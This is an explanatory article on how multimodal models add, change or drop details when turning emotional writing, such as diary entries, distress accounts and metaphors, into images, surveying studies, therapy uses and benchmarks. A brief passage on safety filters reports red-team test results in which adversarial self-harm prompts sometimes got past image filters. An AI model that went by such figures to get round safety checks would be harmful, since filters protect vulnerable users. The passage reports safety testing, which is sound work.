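# Interpretive biases of large multimodal models when turning emotional text into visual descriptions

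## How an emotional text becomes a picture

A large multimodal model is an AI model that handles both text and images, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. People use these models to make pictures from words. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week. Some users start with text about a feeling or a memory, such as a diary entry, an account of leaving home, or a few lines on what depression is like. To turn this text into a picture, a model has to add details the user didn't write, such as a person's age, the room they are in, the lighting, and the exact moment shown. When a model repeatedly makes the same choices and the text gives no reason for them, it has an interpretive bias.

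### From source text to image

A language model first turns the source text, the person's original words, into a visual description of the scene to draw. An image generator then draws it. Papers also call the description an elaboration, an expanded prompt or a revised prompt. Developers build the first step in two main ways.

In one arrangement, a separate language model writes a new prompt in ordinary words, a step that developers call prompt rewriting. OpenAI's 2023 image generator, DALL·E 3, used this method. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote the generator's prompts, and the company had tuned it to expand vague requests, "filling in interesting details". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for customers who used the same generator, gives an example in which "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a prompt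 with a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers could not switch the rewriting off.

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, but automatic prompt rewriting continues. OpenAI's current developer documentation says that its main language model revises image prompts automatically, and gives the example of a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "warm, heartwarming style", although the original specified no mood. Google's rewriter for its Imagen models is on by default, though developers can disable it. In Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, one request for a raccoon in formal clothes yields two descriptions that differ in lighting and in the raccoon's character. The programming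 interface returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so a developer who submits a diary entry of ordinary length never sees the description used to make the picture.

The other arrangement builds the language model into the generator. It reads the request and passes on its internal representation of it, without having to write anything. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, put this as two functions:

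e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt and s is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. The language model f turns both into a text embedding e, a set of numbers that represents the request. The generator g makes the image x from e and random noise ε. The noise differs from run to run, so the picture does too. The open models Qwen-Image and SANA work this way.

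Interpretation also happens in the embedding, where it is harder to inspect than in a rewritten prompt because there is no sentence to read. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026), the report on an open-source image system, shows two Chinese prompts for a paper-cut dragon and phoenix. The prompts differ by one character, the word "and", which breaks up a fixed idiom. Although the meaning stays the same, the resulting pictures differ markedly.

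Many systems now combine the two arrangements. Boogu puts a rewriter in front of a generator that already contains a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but according to the company's documentation, a language model still revises prompts for the later GPT Image models. Some generators also plan before they draw. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a setting that controls how much the model plans, and compares three levels on one prompt about a football team celebrating in a stadium. At the low level, the trophy has a crown. At the medium level, it has a laurel wreath, and crests appear on the shirts. At the high level, a large sign moves from in front of the team into the stands. With one image per level, the differences could be due to chance, but the prompt asked for none of these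 details.

Even a full description leaves some details for the generator to fill in. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation. Some questions concerned details that the prompt did not mention, such as the colour of a letter A when the prompt was just "capital letter a". By step 6 of 28, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as accurate as they would get. Answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably in later steps, which is consistent with the model fixing the arrangement of a scene early and the look of the people in it gradually.

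### System prompts and safety filters

In both arrangements, the system prompt acts on the language model. It governs what the model writes in a rewriting system and shifts the embedding in a built-in system, where it is the s in the formula. Its instructions can serve several purposes at once. In DALL·E 3, the rewriting added detail to requests, removed the names of public figures and gave people specific attributes. OpenAI acknowledged that such rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to nonhuman things.

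Safety filters sit at several points along the chain. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check that can refuse a request before it reaches the generator, and a monitor that checks the text and any images going in, then the finished picture before the user sees it. Self-harm is one of the categories the company tracks, so the filters matter to anyone writing about despair. When OpenAI tested the system with self-harm prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the model GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst produced a permitted picture 76.6% of the time, the filters blocked 22.3%, and forbidden pictures got through 1.13% of the time. These figures show that a risky request often ends in an acceptable picture rather than a refusal, but the prompts were deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often an honest diary entry would hit a filter. This can happen through a rewriter,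 which the Boogu Team recommend using to sanitise unsafe requests before they reach the generator. The writer would then get a milder scene, perhaps without any sign that the text had changed.

### What the text leaves open

A text is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the picture has to show. For example, "I could not get out of bed after she left" doesn't give the speaker's age, gender or ethnicity, or describe the room, and "she" could be a wife, a mother or a daughter. A visual description can leave out nearly all of this by putting "a person" in "a bed", but a picture of a visible person has to show an apparent age and a skin colour.

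In the position paper *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argued that texts and pictures leave out different things. Writers omit what they take for granted, such as the fact that people are wearing clothes. They omit objects that an event implies, such as the tool a monkey uses to cut a cake. They also omit their own surroundings, so a picture of "breakfast" has to show some particular country's breakfast.

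Two further points in the paper matter more for emotional writing, although its examples are ordinary scenes. A text may describe a long event, but an image shows only one moment, so an illustrator has to choose which moment to draw. An image can also be *of* one thing and *about* another, as a photograph of a checked tablecloth and fresh vegetables can be about Italianness. Grief is nearly always something an image is about, so an illustrator has to draw something else, such as a bed or a window, and trust the viewer to make the connection. OpenAI similarly suggests that developers specify scale, atmosphere and colour for wide or low-light scenes "instead of relying on mood words alone", though a diary entry may offer little except mood words.

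Pictures can leave a person's appearance unclear. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for portraits of people with various character traits, such as "a powerless person" and "a friendly person". A few of the subjects faced away from the camera, had something in front of their face, or were too blurred to make out. Depending on the system and the attribute, annotators found no visible cue to gender, skin colour or age in 0% to 11% of images. But asking for a portrait makes a visible face more likely, and the researchers had steered the systems towards colour photographs, so freer requests might produce more ambiguity. Hutchinson and colleagues also propose a different remedy, which is to respond with a varied set of pictures when a text leaves details open.

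### What counts as interpretive bias

An interpretive bias is a systematic tendency, across many outputs, to add, change or drop content in one direction when the source text does not call for it. Park and colleagues define demographic bias more narrowly, as a systematic skew in attributes that the prompt leaves unstated, and they do not score attributes that it states. For "A male computer programmer", they assess age, ethnicity and appearance but not gender. The same rule extends to metaphor and plot.

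One picture cannot establish such a tendency, because the generator has to give the speaker some age and sex. It may draw the speaker in bed as a woman of thirty in one run and as a man of seventy in the next. Showing a tendency requires many runs and a reference distribution to compare them with, such as equal shares or census shares. A model that draws what the writer asked for is not showing bias. Less obviously, a steady tendency that comes from the developer's system prompt does count as bias, even when the developer had good reasons for it, because the writer never sees the prompt and the source text does not call for what it adds.

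Drawing errors, such as leaving out a lamp that the description asks for, should also be separate, but in practice they can lean the same way as defaults. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene in a neutral version, a version that names a stereotypical attribute, and a version that names its opposite. When they asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image they sampled. In scenes where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. Unbiased errors would not split so unevenly. The researchers kept only scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these percentages don't apply to image requests in general. The prompts were also short descriptions with no personal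 story.

The bias takes three forms with emotional texts. One is the demographic default, which is the gender, age or ethnicity that a model tends to give a person when the text states none. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports strong defaults in two commercial image generators, even for prompts like "a person" and "someone", and the defaults differed between the two.

The second form concerns metaphor. If someone writes that depression is a stone on the chest, a model can depict this literally by drawing the stone, or it can draw an exhausted person instead. Either might suit the writer, but a model is biased if it does one of them regardless of the text.

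The third is narrative detail. A single image can show about one moment, so OpenAI tells developers who want a comic strip to give each panel its own "visual beat". A model tends to drop details outside the chosen moment and may invent events to complete the story.

### A diary passage in the chain

The following passage is invented. So are the description and the picture that follow it, which come from no actual system.

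> I could not get out of bed after she left. There was a stone on my chest all morning. Around noon my brother rang, and I let it ring. The second time, I answered.

Suppose a rewriter turns this into the following visual description:

> A young woman with long dark hair lies in an unmade bed in a dim room, with a heavy grey stone on her chest. Rain runs down the window. On the nightstand, her phone lights up with a call she does not answer. The light is cold and blue, and the mood is lonely.

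Suppose the generator then draws a light-skinned woman alone in a wide bed, with a tear on her cheek. The stone on her chest is no bigger than an egg, and the phone on the nightstand is dark.

| | From passage to description | From description to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | the bed; the unanswered call | the young woman; the bed; the rain; the blue light |
| Changed | the stone, from a figure of speech to an object | the heavy stone, now a small one |
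| Dropped | the woman who left; the brother; the second call and the answer | the incoming call |
| Added | gender, youth, hair, rain, a lonely mood | skin colour, a tear, the width of the bed |

The small stone and the dark phone are drawing errors, because they don't match the description. The generator could hardly avoid choosing a skin colour once it had a face to draw, but the rewriter specified a gender when it could have left it open. The most serious loss is from the last sentence of the diary passage, in which somebody picks up the phone. The picture leaves this out. A researcher could not tell from the picture alone which step removed the brother, but the description shows that it happened in the rewriting.

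A single run is not enough to show a bias. If 450 out of 500 runs gave a young woman, and nearly all of them stopped at the unanswered call, the results would show both a demographic default and a narrative default.

### Possible origins of a default

A default may start in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-4o's image generation on the joint distribution of online images and text, so pairings that are common online are common in what the model learned. The Boogu Team point out that a generator has little chance of learning what its captions never describe. A default may also come from tuning to human preferences. Some developers tune towards photorealism and others towards illustration, so the same prompt gives different results by default. Developers can also add a tendency through instructions in the system prompt. Finally, a default may come from the product around the model, with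 its filters, planning steps and routing. Boogu, for example, sends prompts that look simple to a faster model and complex requests to a slower one, so a one-line diary entry and a page-long one may go to different generators.

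## Students' accounts of distress pictured by GPT-4o

In a 2025 study, researchers interviewed twenty Chinese international students at UK universities about their own experiences of mental distress. Such students often face language and cultural barriers when they try to explain distress to a doctor or counsellor, and the researchers wanted to know whether generated pictures could help. The interviews yielded 100 descriptions. GPT-4o elaborated each one under four different sets of instructions, and each elaboration was used to generate one picture. The students then scored the 400 pictures from 0 to 6 for how much they helped to express what they had felt.

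### Scores under four templates

The instructions were templates, fixed wording to which the researchers added a student's description. Each template gave GPT-4o a persona, a role to write in, and the researchers based all four on current counselling practice. One was a basic version, and the others cast the model as an illustrator, a creative artist or a photographer. Each template produced 100 pictures, so its highest possible total was 600.

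| Template | Total score | Mean per picture (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | 284 | 2.84 |
| Basic | 252 | 2.52 |
| Creative artist | 218 | 2.18 |
| Photographer | 210 | 2.10 |

The overall mean was 2.4, and even the illustrator's pictures averaged slightly below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers concluded that prompt design substantially affects how helpful a picture is. The study's design supports this fairly well because every description went through all four templates, so the illustrator template did not get easier material. An artistic role was not enough to improve the ratings, since the basic template scored higher than two of the three artistic ones.

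It is harder to say why the illustrator did best. A template can change both the content of the scene and the style of the picture, so a student who gave a photograph a 1 may have disliked either. With only 20 raters, four or five who strongly disliked photographic pictures of their own distress could also account for much of the 0.74-point gap between the top and bottom templates.

For the question of interpretive bias, the study's main strength is that the students rated the pictures themselves. An outside rater can check whether a picture matches a text, but only the student knows whether it matches the experience. The weakness is that the students rated how helpful the pictures were, not how accurately GPT-4o interpreted their texts. A picture can be unhelpful because GPT-4o changed the story, because the generator drew it badly, or because no picture would have helped that person. A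 picture that gets the facts wrong can still be useful if it gives someone a way to start talking.

*I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit*, a 2026 paper on a reflection tool named ClayFlect, addresses misinterpretation more directly, with a questionnaire that asks people whether the AI's outputs matched what they meant to express and whether at least one "felt misleading or reductive". Answers to the second question would distinguish a picture that distorts an account from one that is merely dull.

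### What the similarity score compared

The researchers also scored the pictures automatically with BLIP-2, a 2023 model that can estimate how similar a picture is to a passage. The correlation between these scores and the students' ratings was 0.027, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. With 400 pictures, this is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The reason may lie partly in which text the researchers gave to BLIP-2. The chain has four stages:

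experience → student's description → GPT-4o's elaboration → picture

BLIP-2 compared the picture with GPT-4o's elaboration, which covers only the last arrow, while the student compared it with the experience, which covers all three. The automatic score therefore did not reflect anything that GPT-4o dropped or changed when it wrote the elaboration. In the invented diary passage from the previous section, the rewriter removed the brother's second call and the answer. A picture of a woman ignoring her phone would match that description perfectly and score well, but the writer, who picked up the phone, might give it a 1.

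This does not prove that GPT-4o lost a great deal in the students' case. The students rated helpfulness, not similarity, and some may have rated more generously than others. The pictures may also have matched their elaborations about equally well, which would leave little variation to correlate with the ratings. Computing the similarity between each picture and the student's own words as well would help test for a loss in the first step. If that score correlated more strongly with the ratings, such a loss would be a likely cause. This comparison could still mislead, because a similarity model may give a high score to a picture of an actual stone when the student wrote figuratively of a stone on the chest.

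### What the study cannot show

Every template instructed GPT-4o to draw a woman unless told otherwise, and to draw a man for the one male participant. This was a sensible way to make the pictures resemble the students, but the pictures are therefore not evidence of which gender GPT-4o draws by default.

The study also did not run any description twice under the same template, so it cannot distinguish a consistent tendency of GPT-4o from a chance result. All the participants were Chinese students describing distress. The study has no accounts from other groups, or of ordinary days from the same students, so a recurring feature could come from the distress, from what these students have in common, or from GPT-4o's tendencies with any text.

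A single picture shows one moment, so it also leaves out how an experience unfolds, such as a term of coping, then sleepless nights, then a talk with a friend. A student might therefore reasonably give a picture a low score even if it shows that moment accurately.

The researchers list GPT-4o's "inherent interpretive biases" among the limitations of their work but do not measure them. Their study shows that people often found pictures of their own distress only moderately helpful and that the instructions made a difference, but not in which direction GPT-4o tends to change an account.

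### How the released data could test for bias

The researchers released the 100 descriptions, the 400 pictures and the ratings, which they describe as the first public dataset of its kind in mental health. Others could use it to look for the tendencies that the study did not measure.

The first job would be to record what each description states: who is present, where the events happen, which expressions are figurative, and how the situation ends. Other people, who had not read the descriptions, would record the same things for the pictures. For any feature, such as the presence of a second person, two rates then matter:

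- the omission rate, which is the share of pictures without a second person when the description mentions one
- the addition rate, which is the share of pictures with a second person when the description mentions none

If the omission rate were, hypothetically, 60% and the addition rate 5%, GPT-4o and the generator would often turn accounts that involve other people into pictures of someone alone, and rarely the reverse. Some omission is unavoidable, so human illustrators could illustrate the same descriptions to provide a reference distribution.

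Comparing the four templates would help to trace the source of the solitary figure. If it appeared at a similar rate under all four, the cause would more likely be GPT-4o, the generator or a shared instruction than any one persona. If it appeared mainly under the photographer template, that persona would be the most likely cause. A researcher would also need the elaborations to separate GPT-4o's influence from the generator's.

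The ratings could then show which changes mattered to the students. The fairest comparison is among the four pictures of a single description, since they share the same student and subject. If students rated pictures that included the friend higher than pictures that left her out, they evidently cared about the omission.

The sample would reveal only strong tendencies. If the 100 descriptions were independent, a share of 50% among one template's pictures would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But five accounts from one student are likely to resemble each other. If their correlation were 0.3, for example, the 100 descriptions would carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 45 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 15 points.

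Re-analysis could not show which gender GPT-4o draws by default, because the prompts included an instruction to draw a woman. Finding out would require running each description many times without that instruction, ideally on a current model as well as on GPT-4o.

### Related work with newer systems

The closest work on newer image models concerns self-description rather than distress. In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, Guan (2026) asked Chinese-speaking adults to write 80 to 150 words about their traits, values or situation, which ChatGPT's image feature turned into a picture. Other participants were randomly assigned to write about a fictional person or neutral subject and see that pictured, or just to look at a ready-made AI image. In the main analysis of 246 people, those who saw a picture of themselves then reported higher self-concept clarity, meaning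 a sense that their beliefs about themselves are clear and consistent. The difference was small (0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations) but still present two to three days later.

Seeing the picture was associated with more reflection and greater clarity mainly among people who felt that it resembled them or related to them personally. Guan measured that feeling after the task and did not manipulate it, so people who already saw themselves clearly may have found it easier to recognise themselves. The experiment suggests that a match matters to the person depicted, but it does not show how often the model achieves one, because it did not compare the content of the pictures with what people had written. The pictures date from June 2025 to March 2026, and the web interface did not reveal a fixed model version, so the results cannot be tied to one model.

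A text-only study offers evidence on the first step of the chain. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people read AI versions of their personal accounts that reframed the events to offer another way to think about them. Participants complained that the AI had simplified their stories and smoothed over tensions they wanted to keep. One called the language "way too healthy", and another wanted a narrative to "retain my original emotions". A reframing tool is supposed to change how an account sounds, so these complaints don't carry over directly to a model that has only been asked to describe a scene. But they show that people notice when a rewrite of their account resolves something they had left unresolved.

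Some developers may want pictures to be soothing. *HealBench* (2026), a set of tests for image generators, scores pictures on how psychologically comforting they are, and its feedback can guide the rewriting of prompts. It also checks whether the picture matches the text, so a pleasant but unrelated landscape should fail. But when an account is bleak, making the picture more comforting can make it less accurate. A student who describes months of isolation may want other people to understand how bad it was, and tuning a prompt rewriter for comfort could lead it to add a sunrise.

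### When the picture speaks for its author

The stakes are higher when the author is also the person in the picture, because readers may take the picture as the author's own statement. An early example is *MentalImager* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a prototype for people who post in online mental health communities. It used a version of Stable Diffusion that draws in a cartoon style. The program extracted keywords from the draft, added one word for the emotion it detected and another from its title, and passed them to the generator with a numerical weight for each. It did not use a language model to write a scene.

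This simple method lost information by removing pronouns and replacing words such as "cheerful" and "grateful" with "happy". In a Reddit post titled "Hopeless", the writer recalled once being "so happy, confident, and lively". The extracted keywords included "happy" and "depressed", but none indicated that the happiness was in the past. A language model that writes full sentences can keep that distinction, though it can also invent details that a list of keywords would not contain.

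Ten raters compared pictures for 20 posts from Reddit's depression forum and scored how well the emotion fitted, from 1 to 5. Pictures made from plain keywords averaged 2.41, and those made from the full text of the post averaged 3.04. Adding the detected emotion and a word from the title to the keywords raised the average to 3.52. The raters had not written the posts, so they could only judge how well the pictures fitted the text.

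Two further experiments used people's own troubles. In the first, 24 students wrote one post with the tool and one without it. They rated their satisfaction with the post at 5.96 out of 7 with the tool and 4.67 without it, and readers reported more empathy and more willingness to reply when the tool was used. In the second, 30 people compared their posts before and after they saw generated pictures. Their agreement that they were not worried about being misunderstood rose from 3.03 to 5.90. However, participants gave both ratings from memory at the end, and they could also edit the text between the two points they were rating.

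These results look much better than the student study's mean of 2.4, but the tasks differ. MentalImager's users saw four pictures at a time, could change the keywords and their weights, and chose which pictures to post. Participants in the student study rated every picture, including those they would have thrown away. Some of the gap may therefore come from MentalImager's users being able to choose and correct their pictures, rather than from better pictures.

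Correction did not solve every problem. Nine of the 24 students reported pictures that were in some way irrelevant to their posts. One had written about a bad experience with certain Chinese traditions and said the pictures could not match what he had in mind. Seven disliked the cartoon style, which suggests the illustrator's success with the students in Britain would not hold for every kind of drawing. Another student wrote about depression and was frightened by the dark pictures she got.

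After such complaints, Zhang and colleagues added a filter for the second experiment that kept 307 extremely negative words from reaching the generator. In one woman's angry post about becoming an adult, the filter removed "hell" and a swear word but kept "kid". She still found a picture she liked, of an angry-looking, red-eyed girl. The filter protects users from disturbing pictures, but it also weakens the language of posts meant to express anger.

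A picture can also change the account itself. Fourteen of the 24 students edited their text after they saw the pictures or adjusted the keywords. One had described the pressure of his studies as "stressful". After he found a picture of a girl curled up in a corner, he wrote that he felt trapped in "a bottomless pit of learning". He may have found the words he had been looking for, or the picture may have made his account darker than his experience. Only he could say which, and his readers' ratings can't settle it, because a more dramatic post can earn more empathy without being more accurate.

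### Wrong pictures in therapy

In therapy, a mistaken picture can affect how a patient feels about the treatment. In *The externalization of internal experiences in psychotherapy through generative artificial intelligence*, Haber, Hadar Shoval and colleagues (2025) tried using generated images in simulated sessions between a psychologist and one volunteer, a 32-year-old teacher they call Meir. A customised version of ChatGPT helped him describe his inner voices as characters, and DALL·E 3 drew them. The first, a cynical old man who told him he was no good at his job, was close to what he had imagined.

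The second was a supportive woman in her sixties with long experience of supervising educators. Before drawing her, ChatGPT summarised the description for Meir to approve. The summary kept her age but gave her a background in "supervision and therapy", and he accepted it. She looked too young in the picture, which he said felt distant from his inner experience. Since the summary had her age right, the mistake came from either the prompt for DALL·E 3 or the drawing. The second version was better, but she looked too determined. He then asked for a woman about 15 years older than the one shown, and accepted the third version.

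Haber and colleagues report that the mismatches caused frustration and a sense of alienation, and that the therapist's help was important in working through them. The case shows that an image may not match a description even after the description has been approved, and that even a small error can matter when the figure represents something the patient needs. A single case is not enough to show that DALL·E 3 tends to make older women look young.

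Patients can also adopt a detail that the image generator supplied. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted visual elicitation in anorexia nervosa*, Chubinidze, Perry and Tchanturia (2025) used DALL·E 3 to make pictures from the metaphors of two patients with anorexia. One had described being buried under a landslide of discarded food. She chose pictures with a fluorescent green glow, and then spoke of toxic gas building up inside her. The researchers treat this as a refinement of her metaphor. She may well have recognised something true in the pictures, but the study can't establish whether she did or whether they suggested the idea to her.

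The same patient, who had described being force-fed through a funnel, rejected two pictures because the figures in them had "too much freedom". Her therapist had already removed pictures that seemed ambiguous or unlikely to fit, so the study provides little evidence of how often DALL·E 3 got a metaphor wrong. Its findings do suggest that pictures are safer to use when someone who knows the patient checks them first and the patient can reject any of the rest.

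Trauma therapy leaves less room for error. In exposure therapy, patients recall traumatic memories under controlled conditions to learn to cope with them, and pictures can help those who avoid the memory. *Describe Me Something You Do Not Remember* (Degenhard, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning, not trial results, to identify what could go wrong if a generator made those pictures for people with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, which can follow repeated trauma. A small correction to a prompt can produce a completely different scene, which could undo the patient's progress and frustrate them enough to drop out, or trigger an unplanned flashback. If cultural or gender bias puts the wrong people in the scene, patients may feel misunderstood and disengage, and the exposure may fail because the picture doesn't resemble what happened.

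The other danger, Degenhard and colleagues warn, is that a generated scene could lead someone to believe falsely that they remember a detail. People with complex trauma often have incomplete memories, so a patient may be unable to say whether the door in the picture was there. Therapists sometimes change a memory on purpose, in a technique called imagery rescripting, but they and the patient know what they are changing. An image generator can change a memory by adding a detail that neither of them requested.

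Seeing AI-edited photographs can distort people's memory of the originals. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs and, after a two-minute break, either the same pictures again or altered versions. In the group that saw AI-edited stills, half of the pictures had changes, such as a different facial expression or an added military vehicle. That group gave false answers to an average of 3.8 of 12 questions about the originals of the changed pictures, compared with 2.3 in the group that saw no edits. When the edit changed a person, 42% of answers were false, compared with 19% without edits.

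The participants had seen those photographs only minutes before, and the photographs were not of their own lives. A memory of one's own worst year might be harder to change in this way, or it might be easier because no original photograph exists to check it against. *MemoryDiorama* (2026) comes closer to studying personal memory. Its system builds animated three-dimensional scenes from people's everyday photos. With these scenes, people recalled more details of the events, but the researchers did not check whether the details were true.

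## Metaphors turned into scenes

People often describe a feeling by comparing it to something else. The invented diary writer who could not get out of bed wrote of "a stone on my chest all morning". Linguists call the thing described the tenor (here, the weight of a loss) and the thing it is compared to the vehicle (the stone). Anyone who illustrates the sentence has to decide whether to draw the stone.

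### Five treatments of one metaphor

A model can draw the metaphor's words, draw its meaning, combine the two, replace it with a stock symbol, or drop it.

| Treatment | A possible picture of the stone on the chest |
|---|---|
| Words | Someone rests in bed with a grey stone on their chest, as calm as if it were a cat |
| Meaning | Someone lies flat, one hand pressed to the breastbone, with last night's clothes still on |
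| Both | The blanket has turned to rock, and the mattress sags under it |
| Stock symbol | A dark cloud hangs over the bed |
| Dropped | Someone lies in bed on an ordinary morning |

Most of these differ in whether the picture contains a stone and whether a viewer can tell that the person feels weighed down. The cloud is a special case because the writer never mentioned it, and it conveys general sadness rather than the feeling of being pinned down. Whether a picture shows only the words or also their meaning also depends on the viewer. If the person under the stone were gasping for breath, most people would see both.

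### Writing out the meaning first

Early image generators did badly when given only the metaphor. In *I Spy a Metaphor*, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's DALL·E 2 the sentence "My bedroom is a pig sty". The images mostly showed pink bedrooms, sometimes with a toy pig in a corner, and little sign of a mess.

The researchers' remedy was to have a language model, a version of GPT-3, work through the metaphor in writing before DALL·E 2 drew anything. Their prompt contained five worked examples, all with the same steps:

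metaphor → objects to include → implicit meaning → visual description

GPT-3 then filled in the last three steps for a new metaphor. For the pig sty metaphor, it listed a messy bedroom and a pig, gave the meaning as "dirty", and described a room full of clothes and rubbish with a pig rooting around in the middle.

They used this method to build a dataset. From six existing collections, they picked metaphors that a picture could show. They removed most of those about smells and sounds but kept those about emotions, since faces and postures can express feelings. Three experts in figurative language checked GPT-3's descriptions and edited 29% of them. For "The news of the accident was a dagger in her heart", GPT-3 had described the dagger and the heart but not the news, so an expert added a woman receiving a phone call. The experts also discarded pictures with missing or misplaced objects. This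 left 6,476 pictures of 1,540 metaphors.

To test the written step without human editing, the researchers hired three professional illustrators, who ranked five pictures for each of 100 metaphors. For each picture, the illustrators also listed up to five changes it needed or marked it as perfect or a "lost cause".

| Generator and input | Average rank (1 is best) | Lost causes | Average changes needed |
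|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, bare metaphor | 3.82 | 31.6% | 2.25 |
| Stable Diffusion, description | 3.40 | 23.3% | 1.83 |
| Stable Diffusion with added sentence structure, description | 3.05 | 18.3% | 1.57 |
| DALL·E 2, bare metaphor | 2.76 | 16.6% | 1.44 |
| DALL·E 2, description | 1.96 | 6.0% | 0.76 |

The descriptions helped both generators, but DALL·E 2 given the metaphor alone still ranked above Stable Diffusion given a description, so the choice of generator mattered at least as much. Human editing and filtering helped further. The illustrators preferred pictures from the finished dataset to unedited ones in 45% of comparisons, preferred the unedited ones in 18%, and rated the rest as ties.

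Naming the objects and the meaning seems to have helped, and not only by making the prompt longer. In a smaller test on 50 metaphors, annotators preferred the pictures from the step-by-step prompt for 27 and those from a prompt that asked directly for the description for 11. But the annotators agreed with each other only modestly, and the simpler prompt also lacked the opening instructions, so the steps may not explain the whole difference.

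The remaining failures came from both models. For a metaphor set on "a moonless night", GPT-3's description was accurate, but DALL·E 2 drew a moon anyway. For a sentence that began "He was like a butterfly in autumn", GPT-3 described a butterfly on a leaf in the first frost and left out the man, and DALL·E 2 drew that description perfectly. In personal writing, leaving out the man would be the worse failure, because the person who has the feeling disappears and nothing in the picture looks wrong.

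All five worked examples in the study put the metaphor's literal image in the scene, so the study does not show how GPT-3 would have treated metaphors by default. For "I've reached my boiling point", the example has a person's head popping out of a pot with steam coming from the ears. That suits a cartoon, but someone writing about a breakdown might hate it. The inputs were single sentences rather than personal accounts, and their writers did not rate the pictures.

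### How often generators draw the vehicle

Two tests from 2026 count a visible vehicle as an error. In *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) gave 1,576 similes to five openly available generators and used object-detection software to look for the vehicle in each picture. A picture of a man eating "bread as hard as stone", for example, should show hard bread but no stone, the vehicle. The software found the vehicle in 30% of pictures from Dreamlike Photoreal, the lowest rate, and in 61% from Qwen-Image, the highest. Qwen-Image was the only one of the five that used a large language model to read the prompt, so better language processing evidently does not always prevent literal depiction. The generators differ in many other ways, though, so the test does not show that the language model caused the higher rate.

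Whether a model drew a metaphor literally depended partly on chance. When a picture showed the metaphor's vehicle, the researchers tried up to five more times with different random noise, stopping at the first picture without it. This cut Qwen-Image's rate of literal pictures from 61% to 24%. A user who gets a literal picture might therefore get a non-literal one by trying again.

Object detection can show that the vehicle is missing from a picture, but not whether the picture still conveys the comparison. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore scores whether the subject is present, the vehicle is absent, the scene makes sense and the figurative meaning comes across. Five commercial generators each made one picture for each of 193 figurative sentences in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. GPT-5.5 judged the pictures, and its scores closely matched those of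 12 people on a sample of 30.

Only 33.6% of the pictures got full marks for keeping the metaphor's vehicle out, compared with more than 70% on each of the other questions. OpenAI's generators have barely improved at this. DALL·E 2, from 2022, got full marks for 32.3% of its pictures, and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, for 33.2%.

But most of these pictures still conveyed what the sentence meant. GPT-Image-2 got full marks for figurative meaning on 86.0% of its pictures and one of the two lowest marks for keeping the vehicle out on 61.1%, so at least 47% of its pictures must have shown the vehicle and also fully conveyed the meaning. Many of the supposed errors therefore combined the literal image with the figurative meaning, which some authors would like.

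The metaphor's vehicle appeared as a literal object in all four languages. For instance, when an Arabic sentence compared a sunset to wine, the image showed a glass of wine in the foreground. Several generators did worse in Arabic and Japanese, but with about 50 sentences per language, small differences could be due to chance. Idioms were difficult throughout, probably because their meaning cannot be worked out from the separate words. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), a broader test of whether generators can reason about a prompt, includes 200 everyday idioms for the same reason.

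Standard checks of image quality can miss the problem. Ma and colleagues ran a common type of check, which measures how much of the prompt's content appears in the picture, on 40 of the sentences. It gave 84% of the pictures a perfect score, and its scores were unrelated to those from the four questions (a correlation of −0.04). Tuning a generator to do well on such checks would reward it for drawing the literal objects in a metaphor, such as the stone.

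Their remedy, like that of Chakrabarty and colleagues, begins with a language model that writes an analysis of the metaphor. It identifies the tenor and the vehicle, then tells the generator to show the vehicle's qualities but not the object itself. This raised the average score for keeping the vehicle out by 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 3, whereas a general warning against unsupported content made no difference. The 2023 study used its written analysis to put the vehicle into the picture, so a developer's instructions can push the same metaphor towards opposite treatments. Some instructions require a literal picture. The image prompt in *Seeing the Poem* (2026), a study of modern Chinese poetry, states that the picture "must depict all the noun elements present in the poem", so a generator that followed it would have to draw the stone.

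### Preferring the literal picture

A system might draw the stone because it misreads the metaphor, or because it understands the metaphor but draws it badly. *More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026), a paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL, offers evidence about how well models understand such phrases. It tests how well eight vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, match phrases to existing pictures. The models did not generate images, and the study used an image generator only to prepare some of the test pictures.

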